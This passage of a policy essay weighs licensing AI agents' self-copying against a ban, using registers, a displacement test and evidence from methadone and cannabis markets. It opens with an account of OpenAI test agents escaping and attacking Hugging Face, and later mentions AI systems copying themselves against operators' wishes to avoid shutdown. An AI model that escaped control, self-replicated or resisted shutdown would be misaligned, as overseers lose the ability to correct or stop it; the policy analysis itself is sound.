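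Warner's register would not have covered these copies, because OpenAI was running them in its own tests and no consumer had appointed them. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible. A register of individual copies might have helped identify the agents sooner, but only if they had carried identifiers they couldn't remove when they escaped.

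### Registers of systems and developers

The European and New York laws are compulsory, so they don't need to offer incentives to join. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to enter high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. High-risk systems are mostly those with certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit. An agent that screens applicants would belong in the database, but the freight company's customs agent probably would not. How agents fit the Act's categories is still unsettled, and *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) treats this as one of its two central problems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

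New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, requires companies to register. Registration starts in November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

Neither New York's register nor the European database counts copies, and both would miss most of the people who might copy illegally. If a registered developer publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist or fraudster who downloads them does not become a developer under New York's law, and the European database is not meant to cover this kind of private use.

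### Legal protection in return for registration

A company that deploys an agent can be liable for a mistake nobody foresaw. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Werbach would encourage registration by offering protection from some of that liability.

His argument begins with what courts need before they can apply the law to an agent's acts. Somebody has to identify the responsible party, trace what caused the harm and establish what authority the agent had, and there must be money to pay a claim. Company registers, securities identifiers and business numbers have long performed this service for complicated participants in markets. Werbach proposes a similar register for agents, run on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls), with three tiers:

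1. Basic registration assigns the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
2. Standard registration turns the agent into a new kind of legal object with defined attributes, and brings legal protections.
3. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a guarantor's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the registrant doesn't. The bond is posted through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can release money automatically. The registrant must also adopt a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that software can read, for resolving disputes.

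Werbach's main incentive to register is limited liability, borrowed from company law. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent causes $2 million of damage and has $500,000 set aside to cover claims. Under ordinary liability, its owner could owe the full $2 million. With limited liability, the owner would lose $500,000 and the victims would bear the other $1.5 million. Werbach also keeps company law's safeguard against abuse, known as piercing the veil, in which a court disregards the limit and makes the owners pay. He expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and the resulting insurance market to sustain registration without a government mandate.

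This is a much better offer for an honest company than Estonia's code. But it might appeal most to companies with the riskiest agents, since they have the most liability to shed, unless insurers and guarantors were good at identifying those agents.

Copying complicates the bargain because, if each copy had its own limit on liability, a company could divide a dangerous job among many copies and keep only a small sum behind each. A single bond for the whole family would provide less money per copy as the family grows. A $400,000 bond provides $10,000 for each of 40 copies but only about $3,300 for each of 121. A copying licence built on Werbach's model would therefore need to tie the size of the bond to the number of copies. This would put a price on copying, which might suit companies with sudden peaks in demand better than a fixed copy limit.

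In July 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of the company Norm Ai jointly proposed a related idea, a legal entity for agents called the AIC. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is their own announcement, so it is an advocate's account. If an AIC came with limited liability, Delaware would face the same question about how much money should be available to pay claims against each copy.

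### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says that nothing in this voluntary framework may be read as authorising compulsory licensing. A separate note by Davis Wright Tremaine says the disclaimer applies to the development and publication of models.

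An agent register deals with a later stage, when someone uses a published model to act in other people's shops and bank accounts. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, likewise treats the registration of advanced models and of autonomous agents as separate regimes. The newsletter AI Frontiers, reporting proposals informed by a workshop that Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026, lists agent registration as a way to trace harm to whoever is responsible. Such tracing doesn't require the government to approve a model before release.

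The order's boundary might fall between two of Warner's bills. His Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, which is much closer than his AI AGENT Act to the preclearance that the order does not authorise. The AI AGENT Act would leave developers free to release a model and would set conditions on agents' access to large platforms.

Because of the order's disclaimer, agencies can't use it as their authority for licensing, but Congress could still give them that authority by statute. The obstacle would be political, since the president who signed the order could veto the bill.

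A copying licence would most easily avoid conflict with the order's disclaimer if it applied to the people and companies that run copies. Open-weight models would make it harder to limit the licence to them, because a regulator who could not find unregistered users might be tempted to stop developers from publishing weights until everyone who downloaded them could be registered. The copying licence would then become a licence to publish, which is the kind of regime the order disclaims.

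## How can we tell whether legal copying would do less harm than a ban?

Licensing does less harm than a ban if the illegal copies it prevents would have done more harm than the registered copies it adds. That condition is hard to check. The illegal share, the number of illegal copies and the total number of copies are easier to measure, but any of these can improve while total harm gets worse. Drug policy has a similar problem. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting goals for drug policy*, distinguish reducing drug use from reducing the harm drugs do. Zero use would do zero harm, but the two goals can conflict when some use continues.

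### Four measures

The figures in this table are invented and cover only self-started copies over one year. Under the ban, 1,000 illegal copies remain. The licence adds 10,000 registered copies, and illegal copies fall to 600 in one version and rise to 1,200 in the other. One unit of harm is the harm an average illegal copy does.

| | Outright ban | Licence, illegal copies fall | Licence, illegal copies rise |
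|---|---|---|---|
| Registered copies | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal copies | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Total copies | 1,000 | 10,600 | 11,200 |
| Illegal share | 100% | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| Total harm if a registered copy does 1% of the harm of an illegal one | 1,000 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Total harm if a registered copy does 10% of the harm of an illegal one | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,200 |

The share of copies that are illegal drops steeply in both versions, even though one of them has more illegal copies than there would be under the ban. A regulator could lower the share further without making anyone safer, just by registering more harmless copies. With 1,200 illegal copies, for example, 118,800 registered ones would bring the share to 1%.

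The number of illegal copies is more useful, but judging a licence by that number alone treats registered copies as harmless, while using the total number of copies treats them as equal in harm to illegal ones. Registered copies probably do some harm, but less than illegal ones, so a fair comparison has to include an estimate of how much safer they are.

### The displacement test

Let I₀ be the number of illegal copies under the ban, I₁ the number under the licence, and L the number of legal copies that the licence adds. If each legal copy does harm h and each illegal copy does harm H, then:

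- harm under the ban = H × I₀
- harm under the licence = h × L + H × I₁

The licence does less harm when h × L + H × I₁ is less than H × I₀. Subtracting H × I₁ from both sides gives h × L < H × (I₀ − I₁), and dividing both sides by H × L gives:

(I₀ − I₁) / L > h / H

The left side is the displacement rate, the fall in illegal copies for each legal copy added. The right side is the harm of a legal copy divided by the harm of an illegal one.

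If illegal copies fall from 1,000 under a ban to 600 under a licence with 10,000 registered copies, the displacement rate is 400 / 10,000, or 4%. The licence then does less harm than the ban only if a registered copy does less than 4% of the harm of an illegal one. If illegal copies rise to 1,200, the rate is −2%, and the licence does more harm even if registered copies do none.

The licence can do less harm than a ban only if the ban works badly, because licensed copies reduce harm by displacing illegal ones. A perfectly enforced ban would leave no illegal copies to displace. Even if a ban left 600, the better version of the licence wouldn't reduce harm.

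The 4% threshold could be easy or hard to meet, depending on what the illegal copies do. A registered copy that fills in customs forms surely does much less than 4% of the harm of a copy that breaks into computers. But it may do about as much harm as an unregistered copy of the same model doing the same job, because registration alone doesn't change what a copy does.

This matters because hobbyists would take up a licence more readily than criminals. Suppose hobbyists own 400 of the 1,000 illegal copies, which do one unit of harm each, and criminals own the other 600, which do ten units each. If only the hobbyists switch to licensed copies, the number of illegal copies falls by 40% but their harm falls by only about 6% (400 units out of 6,400). To pass the test, each of the 10,000 registered copies would have to do less than 0.04 units of harm, which is 0.6% of the harm of the average illegal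 copy. H should therefore be the average harm of the copies the licence displaces, which could be far below the average for all illegal copies.

Only 400 of the 10,000 registered copies in the example replace an illegal one. The other 9,600 are new, mostly because law-abiding companies would not have made them under a ban. Some of the new copiers might later make unregistered copies, which is one way illegal copies could rise to 1,200. The economists Cawley and Dragone use a theoretical model to examine the same dispute about addictive goods. Advocates of a safer substitute expect addicts to switch to it, while opponents expect it to attract abstainers, some of whom may end up using the original good. Cawley and Dragone identify conditions under which each side is right.

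### Estimating the numbers

The harm from each copy depends partly on how long it runs and how much it does. *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter of a tobacco report by the US Institute of Medicine, uses a formula from the drug policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter, in which total harm equals the harm per use times the amount each user consumes times the number of users. For AI, these would be the harm per hour, the hours each copy runs and the number of copies. A registered sub-agent that runs for an hour would do only about 0.14% as much harm as an illegal copy that runs for a month, if both were equally harmful per hour.

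The three factors can affect one another, since making something safer may encourage people to do more of it, to varying degrees. The Institute of Medicine cites a study in which air bags cut road deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, even though drivers seem to have become less careful and more pedestrians and cyclists died. Low-tar and filter cigarettes turned out much worse, because more people smoked and the average smoker smoked more. The air bag result also shows that a policy can reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto other people. A copying licence that passed the displacement test could do the same if, for example, companies gained legal copies while the public faced more fraud.

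Researchers have derived the same test for recycling. In an article for the International Society for Industrial Ecology, one of them explains that recycling helps the environment only by reducing the production of more damaging materials. If a tonne of recycled material does half the damage of a tonne of new material, ten recycled tonnes must displace more than five new ones to reduce total damage. The researcher complains that none of the European Commission's 2018 indicators for the circular economy, its programme for reusing materials, concerned displaced production. A copying regulator could easily make the same mistake by publishing the number of registered copies as evidence of success.

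Lowe, Bimpizas-Pinis and colleagues (2024) write in *Methods to estimate the circular economy rebound effect* that how much one good displaces another depends on their prices and on whether buyers will accept one in place of the other. They found few studies that dealt directly with this effect in recycling and reuse, even though recycled materials are sold openly. Illegal AI copies would be hidden, so the effect would probably be harder to study.

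Nobody can observe the same country under a ban and a licence at the same time, so at least one of I₀ and I₁ would always be a guess. Suppose the estimates are 1,000 illegal copies under a ban and 600 under a licence, and each could be 30% too high or too low. The licence could then have done anything from removing 880 illegal copies to adding 80, and the displacement rate could be between −0.8% and 8.8%. If unregistered copies can multiply, an estimate of I₁ could soon be out of date. A government that wanted to use the test would need to start estimating illegal copies before it issued any licences.

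### Benefits and rare disasters

The test counts only harm, but companies would register copies because they do useful work. If each registered copy brings a benefit b, the test should replace h with h − b. Where illegal copies rise from 1,000 to 1,200, they do 200 extra units of harm. The 10,000 registered copies would offset this if each did at least 0.02 units more good than harm. A government could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should then argue that the licence's benefits justify the extra harm, because the licence would not reduce harm.

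The average harm recorded per copy can miss the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that a registered copy normally does $10 of damage but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Its expected harm is about $1,010, almost all of it from the possible disaster. In a year with 10,000 such copies, there would be a 99% chance of no disaster, in which case the recorded average would be $10. If an illegal copy did $1,000 of harm, the registered copy would then look a hundred times safer, even though it was slightly more dangerous.

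Displacing some illegal copies may also achieve little if a single copy is enough to cause a disaster. If each illegal copy independently had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be above 99% with either 1,000 copies or 600. If each had a chance of one in 100,000, the same reduction would cut the overall risk from about 1% to 0.6%, which is well worth having. The value of displacement depends on how likely each copy is to cause a disaster, and nobody has a reliable figure for this.

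The Institute of Medicine suggests holding harm reduction policies to a higher standard of proof, because the effects of a failed one may be hard to reverse. It recommends taking one step at a time and monitoring the results closely. For copying, this would mean starting with a low copy limit. A small trial could measure everyday problems such as fraud well, but would reveal very little about one-in-a-million risks. Copies that run from the same weights may also share a fault, so a year without trouble from 10,000 of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

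### Enforcement and the case for a taxed legal market

Enforcement costs also belong in the comparison. The Institute of Medicine counts them as a harm, along with greater intrusion by the state. Suppose an illegal copy does $1,000 of harm and a registered one $10. A ban that left 1,000 illegal copies would result in $1 million of harm, while a licence that left 600 illegal copies and 10,000 registered ones would result in $700,000. The licence would reduce harm by $300,000, or $30 per registered copy. If running the register, auditing copies and pursuing the remaining illegal ones cost over $300,000 more than enforcing the ban, the ban would be the better policy.

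There is a good argument that a legal market should be cheaper to police. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) compares a ban on drugs with a legal, taxed market and concludes that the tax could reduce consumption by more than even an efficient ban.

In Becker and colleagues' model, a ban works by raising illegal sellers' costs. Sellers spend money avoiding the police, lose goods to confiscation and risk punishment, and they pass these costs on to buyers in higher prices. How much consumption falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy for each 1% change in price. Becker and colleagues say no reliable estimates exist for illegal drugs, but the available ones centre on about one-half, ignoring the minus sign. If the elasticity stayed at one-half, doubling the price would cut consumption by about 29%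 but raise total spending by about 41%. In a competitive market that spending covers the sellers' costs, so a tougher ban would draw more resources into the illegal trade even as people bought less.

A tax also raises the price, but the government collects the extra money. Suppose a good costs $10 to supply legally, and enforcement raises the cost of supplying it illegally to $50. With a tax of $39, legal sellers could charge $49 and undercut the illegal ones, who would close down or start paying the tax. People would consume about as much as under the ban, but the police would have far fewer illegal sellers to catch. The government could then increase both the tax and the penalties for evading it, which would push the price above $50 and consumption below its level under the ban. Becker and colleagues show that this higher price would be better for society as a whole when demand is inelastic,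 meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces consumption by less than 1%.

The result depends on the assumptions that the government can punish untaxed sellers severely enough to make evasion unprofitable, and that making a good illegal does not greatly reduce demand for it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on the second assumption is unclear.

In *Marijuana on Main Street?*, Jacobi and Sovinsky used Australian surveys from 2001, 2004 and 2007 to estimate how much legality affects demand for cannabis. Only 53% of respondents had reasonably easy access to the drug, and 17% of non-users gave its illegality as a reason for not using it. Jacobi and Sovinsky estimate that if cannabis became legal and easy to get, the proportion of people using it would rise by 48%, to 19.4%. With a 25% tax, it would still rise by 40%. To keep underage use at its existing level, the price would have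 to be $158 a gram, about four times the current price, and they expect that most users would then turn to the black market.

These are a model's predictions, but one was close to the actual figure. For a state of Colorado's size, the model predicted about $61.5 million a year in cannabis tax, and Colorado collected $56.1 million in 2014. This match supports the model's estimate of legal sales more than its estimate of how many people would start using the drug.

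Both assumptions are also doubtful for AI copying. Most companies would obey an outright ban, so it would greatly reduce their demand for self-started copies, and a licence would bring that demand back. A licence is hard to enforce against hobbyists, who can run an open-weight model at home with little risk of detection, so a high fee would make evasion cheaper than registering. If the risk of a penalty adds the equivalent of $1 an hour to the cost of an unregistered copy, the fee, paperwork and delay together have to cost less than $1 an hour. In the drug example, enforcement added $40 to the illegal price, which left room for a substantial tax.

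Prices and penalties would have no direct effect on an AI system that copies itself against its operators' wishes. Becker and colleagues note that when illegal sellers can't pay large fines, governments would have to imprison them or punish them in other costly ways, but a government can't fine or imprison an AI system that nobody controls.

A tax leaves legal copying open to anyone willing to pay, but once a copy limit is reached, the next applicant must go without or copy illegally. For ordinary agents, a regulator would probably do better to sell permits for extra copies at a rising price than to turn applicants away. A fixed limit makes more sense where the main concern is a rare disaster.

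Becker and colleagues do not rule out banning something harmful enough. They calculate that, at an elasticity of one-half, a war on drugs is better than leaving the market alone only if drug use harms society by more than twice its value to users. A freight company's AI customs agent is very unlikely to do that much harm relative to its value, but an agent that spreads to computers beyond its operator's control might well. The right tax on that kind of copying could be so high that nobody would pay it, which would have much the same effect as a ban.

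## Does supplying methadone legally reduce illegal opioid use?

Methadone programmes reduce heroin use among the people they treat, who die less often in treatment than out of it. The effect on everyone else is harder to establish, because some of the legal supply reaches people it wasn't prescribed for. British evidence suggests that watching patients take their doses limits this diversion. Researchers disagree about the results of a looser scheme in British Columbia, where prescribers decided whether to require supervision.

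### How a methadone programme works

Methadone is an opioid, like heroin, and most patients swallow it as a liquid once a day. It acts on the same receptors in the brain, so it prevents withdrawal, relieves cravings and blocks the effects of heroin, as *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* explains. At a stable dose it doesn't cause euphoria or sedation, so patients can work and drive.

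A doctor first diagnoses opioid dependence, which should keep out people who have never used opioids or use them only occasionally. The patient then enrols and starts on a low dose, which the doctor raises gradually. In the early months, a pharmacist or nurse watches the patient swallow each dose. Patients who do well can take some doses at home, at first for a day or so each week and later for longer. During the covid-19 pandemic, several countries relaxed these rules and let patients take home up to 14 days' supply, according to *Substance use disorders and COVID-19*.

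Supervision is strictest at the start of treatment partly because that is a dangerous time. *Retention of patients in opioid substitution treatment* notes growing evidence that the risk of death remains high in the first four weeks, and again in the first four weeks after a patient stops. Take-home doses make it easier to hold down a job, but patients can also sell, give away or stockpile them.

### Heroin use and deaths among patients

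The best trial evidence is in Cochrane's *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy*, a 2009 review by Mattick and colleagues. Its 11 randomised trials, with 1,969 participants, compared methadone with a placebo, detoxification, drug-free rehabilitation or a waiting list. Methadone kept more people in treatment. In the six trials with usable data on heroin use, patients on methadone were about a third less likely to be using heroin (risk ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.78). The trials used urine and hair tests as well as patients' own reports.

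If, for illustration, 60 of every 100 untreated people kept using heroin, then by this ratio about 40 of every 100 would keep using it on methadone. Supplying 100 people would therefore reduce the number of heroin users by 20, a displacement rate of 20%. This is far higher than the 4% in the earlier example of AI copies, mainly because the diagnosis requirement means nearly every legal dose goes to someone who was already using opioids.

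The trials provide much weaker evidence on deaths and crime. In the four trials that measured deaths, the risk ratio was 0.48, but the confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 2.39, so the results are consistent with methadone preventing nine deaths in ten or more than doubling them. For criminal activity the ratio was 0.39, which was also consistent with methadone making no difference. The physician Alexander Walley, commenting on the Cochrane review, notes that the evidence for fewer deaths comes from observational studies.

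Sordo, Barrio and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that follow people with opioid dependence through periods in and out of treatment. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* gives pooled figures from one such review and grades the certainty of the evidence as very low. About 36 people died per 1,000 followed for a year out of methadone treatment, compared with about 11 per 1,000 in treatment. People who leave treatment may have relapsed or fallen ill, so they might have died more often than those who stayed even if the treatment had no effect.

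Newer studies find the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. In New South Wales between 2012 and 2018, about 8 people per 1,000 died each year during treatment with methadone or similar drugs and about 12 after leaving it, according to *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment*. *Cohort Profile*, which describes Scotland's linked health records, reports that the risk of death was 70% lower in treatment than out of it. But drug-related deaths in this group rose from about 6 per 1,000 a year in 2011–12 to about 21 in 2019–20, and the risk increased for people in treatment too. A legal supply can't fully protect people who still buy from a more dangerous illegal one.

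### New heroin users in Zurich

The best-known evidence on whether a legal supply attracts new users comes from Zurich. Nordt and Stohler (2006), in *Incidence of heroin use in Zurich, Switzerland*, used the canton's register of methadone and buprenorphine patients to estimate when people had started taking heroin. They estimated that the number of new users fell by 82%, from about 850 in 1990 to about 150 in 2002. They suggested that treating heroin dependence as an illness had made the drug unattractive to young people.

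The fall in new heroin use is strong evidence that generous treatment need not cause a surge, but weak evidence that treatment caused the decline. Swiss law has regulated methadone for opioid dependence since 1975, according to *Association between methadone dose and concomitant cocaine use in methadone maintenance treatment*, so a legal supply existed both while heroin use was rising and while it was falling, although far fewer patients received it in the early years. The decline also extended beyond Zurich. *Estimating incidence trends in regular heroin use in 26 regions of Switzerland* found that the differences between cantons disappeared and new heroin use settled at a low level across the country.

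New heroin use also fell sharply in Spain, from around 1.5 new users per 1,000 people aged 10 to 44 in the late 1980s to 0.05 in 2005, according to estimates in *A multi-state model to estimate incidence of heroin use*. Spain is an imperfect comparison because heroin users there also became much more likely to enter treatment during those years. Still, heroin may have gone out of fashion in both countries regardless of methadone.

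Many people enter treatment years after they start taking heroin, so researchers have to estimate how many recent starters have yet to appear in the register. If people who started around 2000 were slower to seek help than earlier users, or never sought it, the true fall was smaller than 82%.

### Supervised doses in Britain

Britain kept supplying methadone but began supervising patients as they took it, and Scotland made this change several years before England. During the 1990s, methadone contributed to as many drug-related deaths in the UK as heroin. Two general practices in Glasgow began supervising doses in 1992, and supervision spread across Scotland between 1995 and 2000. In England, a 1995 survey of pharmacists found no supervised dosing, and it spread mainly between 1999 and 2005.

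In *Impact of supervision of methadone consumption on deaths related to methadone overdose*, Strang, Hall and colleagues (2010) compared the two countries' yearly deaths from methadone overdose per million daily doses prescribed, counting 60 milligrams as one daily dose. The table gives their results for deaths in which methadone was the only drug reported.

| | 1993–96 | 1997–2000 | 2005–08 | When supervision mainly spread |
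|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland: deaths per million daily doses | 19.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1995–2000 |
| England: deaths per million daily doses | 27.1 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 1999–2005 |

The difference in timing is the most persuasive part of this evidence, because most other explanations would have affected both countries at once. Strang and colleagues also considered several other explanations, and found no sign that more users had switched from injecting to smoking. Heroin did not become scarce, since deaths from it rose over the period. Doctors raised doses and daily dispensing became more common, but these changes were small compared with the spread of supervision.

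One weakness is that the amount of methadone prescribed per person grew 18-fold in Scotland and sevenfold in England. If many of the extra doses went to stable, low-risk patients, deaths per dose would have fallen even if supervision had achieved nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of deaths also fell for several years in each country after peaking around 1997, while prescribing kept growing. *How better methadone prescribing has saved more than 2,500 lives*, published on the website Straight Statistics, estimates that better prescribing prevented over 2,600 methadone-only deaths in the two countries between 2001 and 2008. This estimate depends on what the death rate would otherwise have been, so the growth in prescribing makes it uncertain too.

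The figures also don't show who died. King's College London, announcing the results, explained that supervision stops patients from stockpiling methadone, which gives them less opportunity to overdose or pass the drug on. The fall in deaths could therefore reflect fewer overdoses among patients, less methadone reaching other people, or both. The evidence is consistent with supervision having reduced diversion, but nobody measured the diverted doses.

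Some leakage is accidental. *Awareness of the need for safe storage of Methadone at home* describes methadone as a sweet green liquid that appeals to children, and cites research in which only half of patients stored it safely. Methadone can also still harm patients under supervision. *Scotland's 2009–2015 methadone-prescription cohort* followed 36,347 patients and recorded 546 methadone-specific deaths and 320 heroin-specific deaths.

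The US government loosened supervision again in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, by allowing more take-home doses. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* found that monthly deaths jumped that April, by about 46 among white men and 28 among white women. Deaths in both groups then declined at about the same rate as before the change. The jump might have had little to do with take-home doses, because the pandemic disrupted so much else at the time. Growing diversion of methadone to other people would probably have made the later trend worse. Supervision may matter most in the early months of treatment. If so, letting established patients take doses home would be a reasonable compromise.

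### British Columbia's "safer supply"

In March 2020 British Columbia let doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe pharmaceutical opioids to people at risk from the illegal supply, which often contained fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. This policy, known as prescribed safer supply, was meant mainly to replace contaminated street drugs, and recipients did not have to want treatment. Prescribers could offer up to 14 hydromorphone tablets a day along with morphine capsules, and could decide whether someone had to watch the recipient take them.

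*Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality* (Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues, 2024) matched 5,356 people who received opioids under the guidance with the same number who did not but had similar health, housing and treatment histories. In the week after receiving at least one day's supply, recipients were 61% less likely to die of any cause and 55% less likely to die of an overdose. With at least four days' supply, the risk of death was 91% lower. Hospital and emergency visits did not change significantly.

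The researchers could not randomise people, and a 91% reduction seems too large to come from the tablets alone. Someone who collects a prescription four days in a week is probably well enough to reach a pharmacy and in regular contact with a clinic. About half of each group was also receiving methadone or a similar treatment at the start. Among people with no such treatment in the previous 30 days, the estimated benefit was similar, but the researchers could no longer rule out the possibility of no benefit.

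In *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes*, Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2024) studied outcomes across the whole province. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in British Columbia with changes in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which had not adopted the policy. Relative to those provinces, British Columbia's hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 3.2 per 100,000 people each quarter, from a base of 5.7. There was no clear change in deaths.

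In a follow-up, *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses*, Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2025) used data to the end of 2023 and compared the province with a weighted average of six others. They found a smaller increase of 1.66 admissions per 100,000, or 33%, which is about 93 extra admissions a quarter. The increase grew to 58% after the province also decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs in 2023.

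The two teams' findings on deaths are compatible. If recipients had died at the same rate as their matched controls, about 60 would have died in the weeks after they received opioids, rather than the 24 that Slaunwhite and colleagues counted. The difference would be about 36 lives saved in 17 months, or about six a quarter. The province-wide estimate in the follow-up is consistent with a range from about 170 fewer deaths a quarter to about 290 more. A real benefit to recipients would be far too small to detect in that estimate, because only 7.6% of people with an opioid use disorder received the drugs.

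Admissions are harder to reconcile. Recipients made 395 overdose-related hospital and emergency visits in the weeks after receiving opioids, around 70 a quarter, so recipients are unlikely to account for most of the 93 extra admissions. Nguyen and colleagues think diversion is a likely explanation. Some recipients have traded their tablets for illegal drugs, and cheap tablets with a reputation for safety could attract people with no opioid tolerance. A small programme can supply a lot of tablets. In June 2023 it had 4,619 recipients, who would have received nearly 65,000 hydromorphone tablets a day at the maximum prescription. If they passed on one in ten, about 6,500 tablets a day would reach other people.

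The illegal supply might also have become more dangerous during the same period in British Columbia than elsewhere, which would raise admissions without any diversion. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for different trends between provinces and for pandemic restrictions, but had no data on the illegal supply. Slaunwhite and colleagues could not tell from health records whether recipients took their drugs or passed them on. Neither team measured diversion, so the main disagreement about the policy remains unresolved.

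In February 2025 British Columbia's government decided that recipients would have to take these drugs under a health professional's supervision, starting with new patients. Britain had adopted much the same rule in the 1990s, and both governments acted after diversion had become a concern.

### Supervising AI copies

A registered copy that runs only on an audited host would be the AI equivalent of a supervised methadone dose. An audited host is a cloud provider or data centre that auditors inspect and that does not let customers remove the weights. The freight company could start forty copies of its customs agent there, but it could not move any of them to its own server. A company with a record of clean audits might earn permission to run copies on its own hardware, which would be the equivalent of a take-home dose.

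AI copying calls for stricter rules than methadone because a leaked set of weights can supply any number of further copies, while a diverted dose can kill someone but is gone once swallowed. If each of 10,000 registered copies independently had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of leaking its weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 63%, and one could be enough to supply an illegal market. Britain and British Columbia could tighten their rules and expect the leaked drugs to run out, but a regulator could not recall leaked weights. Regulators should therefore require audited hosts at first and relax that rule later, if at all.

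Supervising copies also takes more work than supervising methadone, because a pharmacist is largely done once the patient has swallowed the dose, while a host has to watch a copy for as long as it runs. Confining copies to a host wouldn't stop customers from using them for fraud there. It would also achieve much less for open-weight models, which people can run without one.

The larger difference is in who uses the service. Methadone patients are an existing group whom a doctor can identify, each wants a limited amount, and withdrawal gives them a strong reason to keep coming back. The nearest equivalent for AI copying would be companies that already depended on AI agents before a ban. They have a continuing need, which a regulator could check against their past computing bills. A licence limited to these companies, and to about as many copies as they ran before, would displace illegal copies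 at a higher rate than one open to newcomers. It would also be unfair to new companies and reward whoever had copied most before the rules arrived. Even these companies may not want a limited amount, as patients do, since a company that finds forty copies profitable may well want four hundred.

Hobbyists are easier to compare with occasional drug users, whom a methadone programme would turn away. Hobbyists like being able to run a copy at home, but few depend on it, and having to use an audited host would remove much of the appeal.

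Methadone gives patients relief from withdrawal, which is a large part of what they were buying heroin for. A registered copy on an audited host offers nothing comparable to a fraudster, or to an AI system trying to avoid being shut down. Criminals differ from methadone patients in this respect, even though many of those patients also break the law to get what they need.

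## Have licensed cannabis markets displaced illegal ones?

Licensed shops in Canada have taken over most of the cannabis trade, but in California unlicensed sellers still supply more than half of the cannabis people use. Uruguay and Germany limit legal supply more tightly and have moved much less of the trade into legal channels. Use is higher in Canada and California than it was before their shops opened, while Germany has seen no clear change so far.

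| Place | Legal channel | Legal part of the market | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Licensed shops and websites | 78% in the year to September 2022; 72% in 2024 | Spending; users' reports of where they buy |
| California | Licensed shops, with local taxes and bans | About 40% in 2024 | Weight consumed |
| Uruguay | Pharmacies, clubs and home growing, all with registration | 5–6% from the pharmacies' suppliers at the end of 2017 | Approved output against the estimated size of the market |
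| Germany | Non-profit growing associations and home growing | In 2025, associations supplied at most 3.5% of users, and 21.4% mainly grew their own | Users, by source |

These measures can differ even within one market. If legal cannabis costs more than illegal cannabis, the legal market's share of spending is larger than its share by weight. For example, if legal cannabis costs $8 a gram and illegal cannabis $6.50, a legal share of 78% by spending is about 74% by weight.

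### Canada's licensed shops

Canada's Cannabis Act came into force in October 2018. The provinces decide how shops operate, so Alberta has private shops while Quebec has a government monopoly. *Weeding out the dealers*, by the economists Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), describes a poor start for the legal market. Quebec's shops were so short of stock in early 2019 that they opened only from Wednesday to Sunday, and legal suppliers neglected quality while they tried to produce more. Illegal sellers were still meeting the demand of over 40% of Canadians in the third quarter of 2019.

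The legal share then grew quickly. *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* (2025) estimates that Canadians spent 6.72 billion Canadian dollars on cannabis in the year to September 2022, 5.23 billion of it from legal sources. In the government's 2024 survey, 72% of users said they bought from legal shops or websites, up from 37% in 2019, according to Marijuana Moment (2024). Only 16% had named an illegal source in 2019, so nearly half of users must have given another answer, such as friends or home growing. The answers also depend on people knowing which sources are legal. A third of all respondents in 2024 said they didn't know how to identify a legal shop, and 56% said the same about websites.

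A third measure gives a similar result. StratCann's *Cannabis industry’s contribution to Canada’s GDP continues to increase* (2025) reports that the legal industry added $8.3 billion to the economy in 2024 and the illegal one nearly $2.6 billion, so the legal share was about 76%. This figure covers growing as well as selling.

A narrower price gap was one reason for the shift. Legal dried cannabis cost over $3 a gram more than illegal cannabis in 2019 but $1.49 more in 2023, according to Business of Cannabis' *Overwhelming majority 80 of Canadian cannabis now sourced from legal distributors*. The researchers it cites also credit a wider range of products, growing trust in legal suppliers and easier access to shops. Statistics Canada's *Canada’s cannabis business since legalization* (2026) counted 3,295 cannabis retailers with employees at the end of 2025, or about nine for every 100,000 people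 aged 15 and over.

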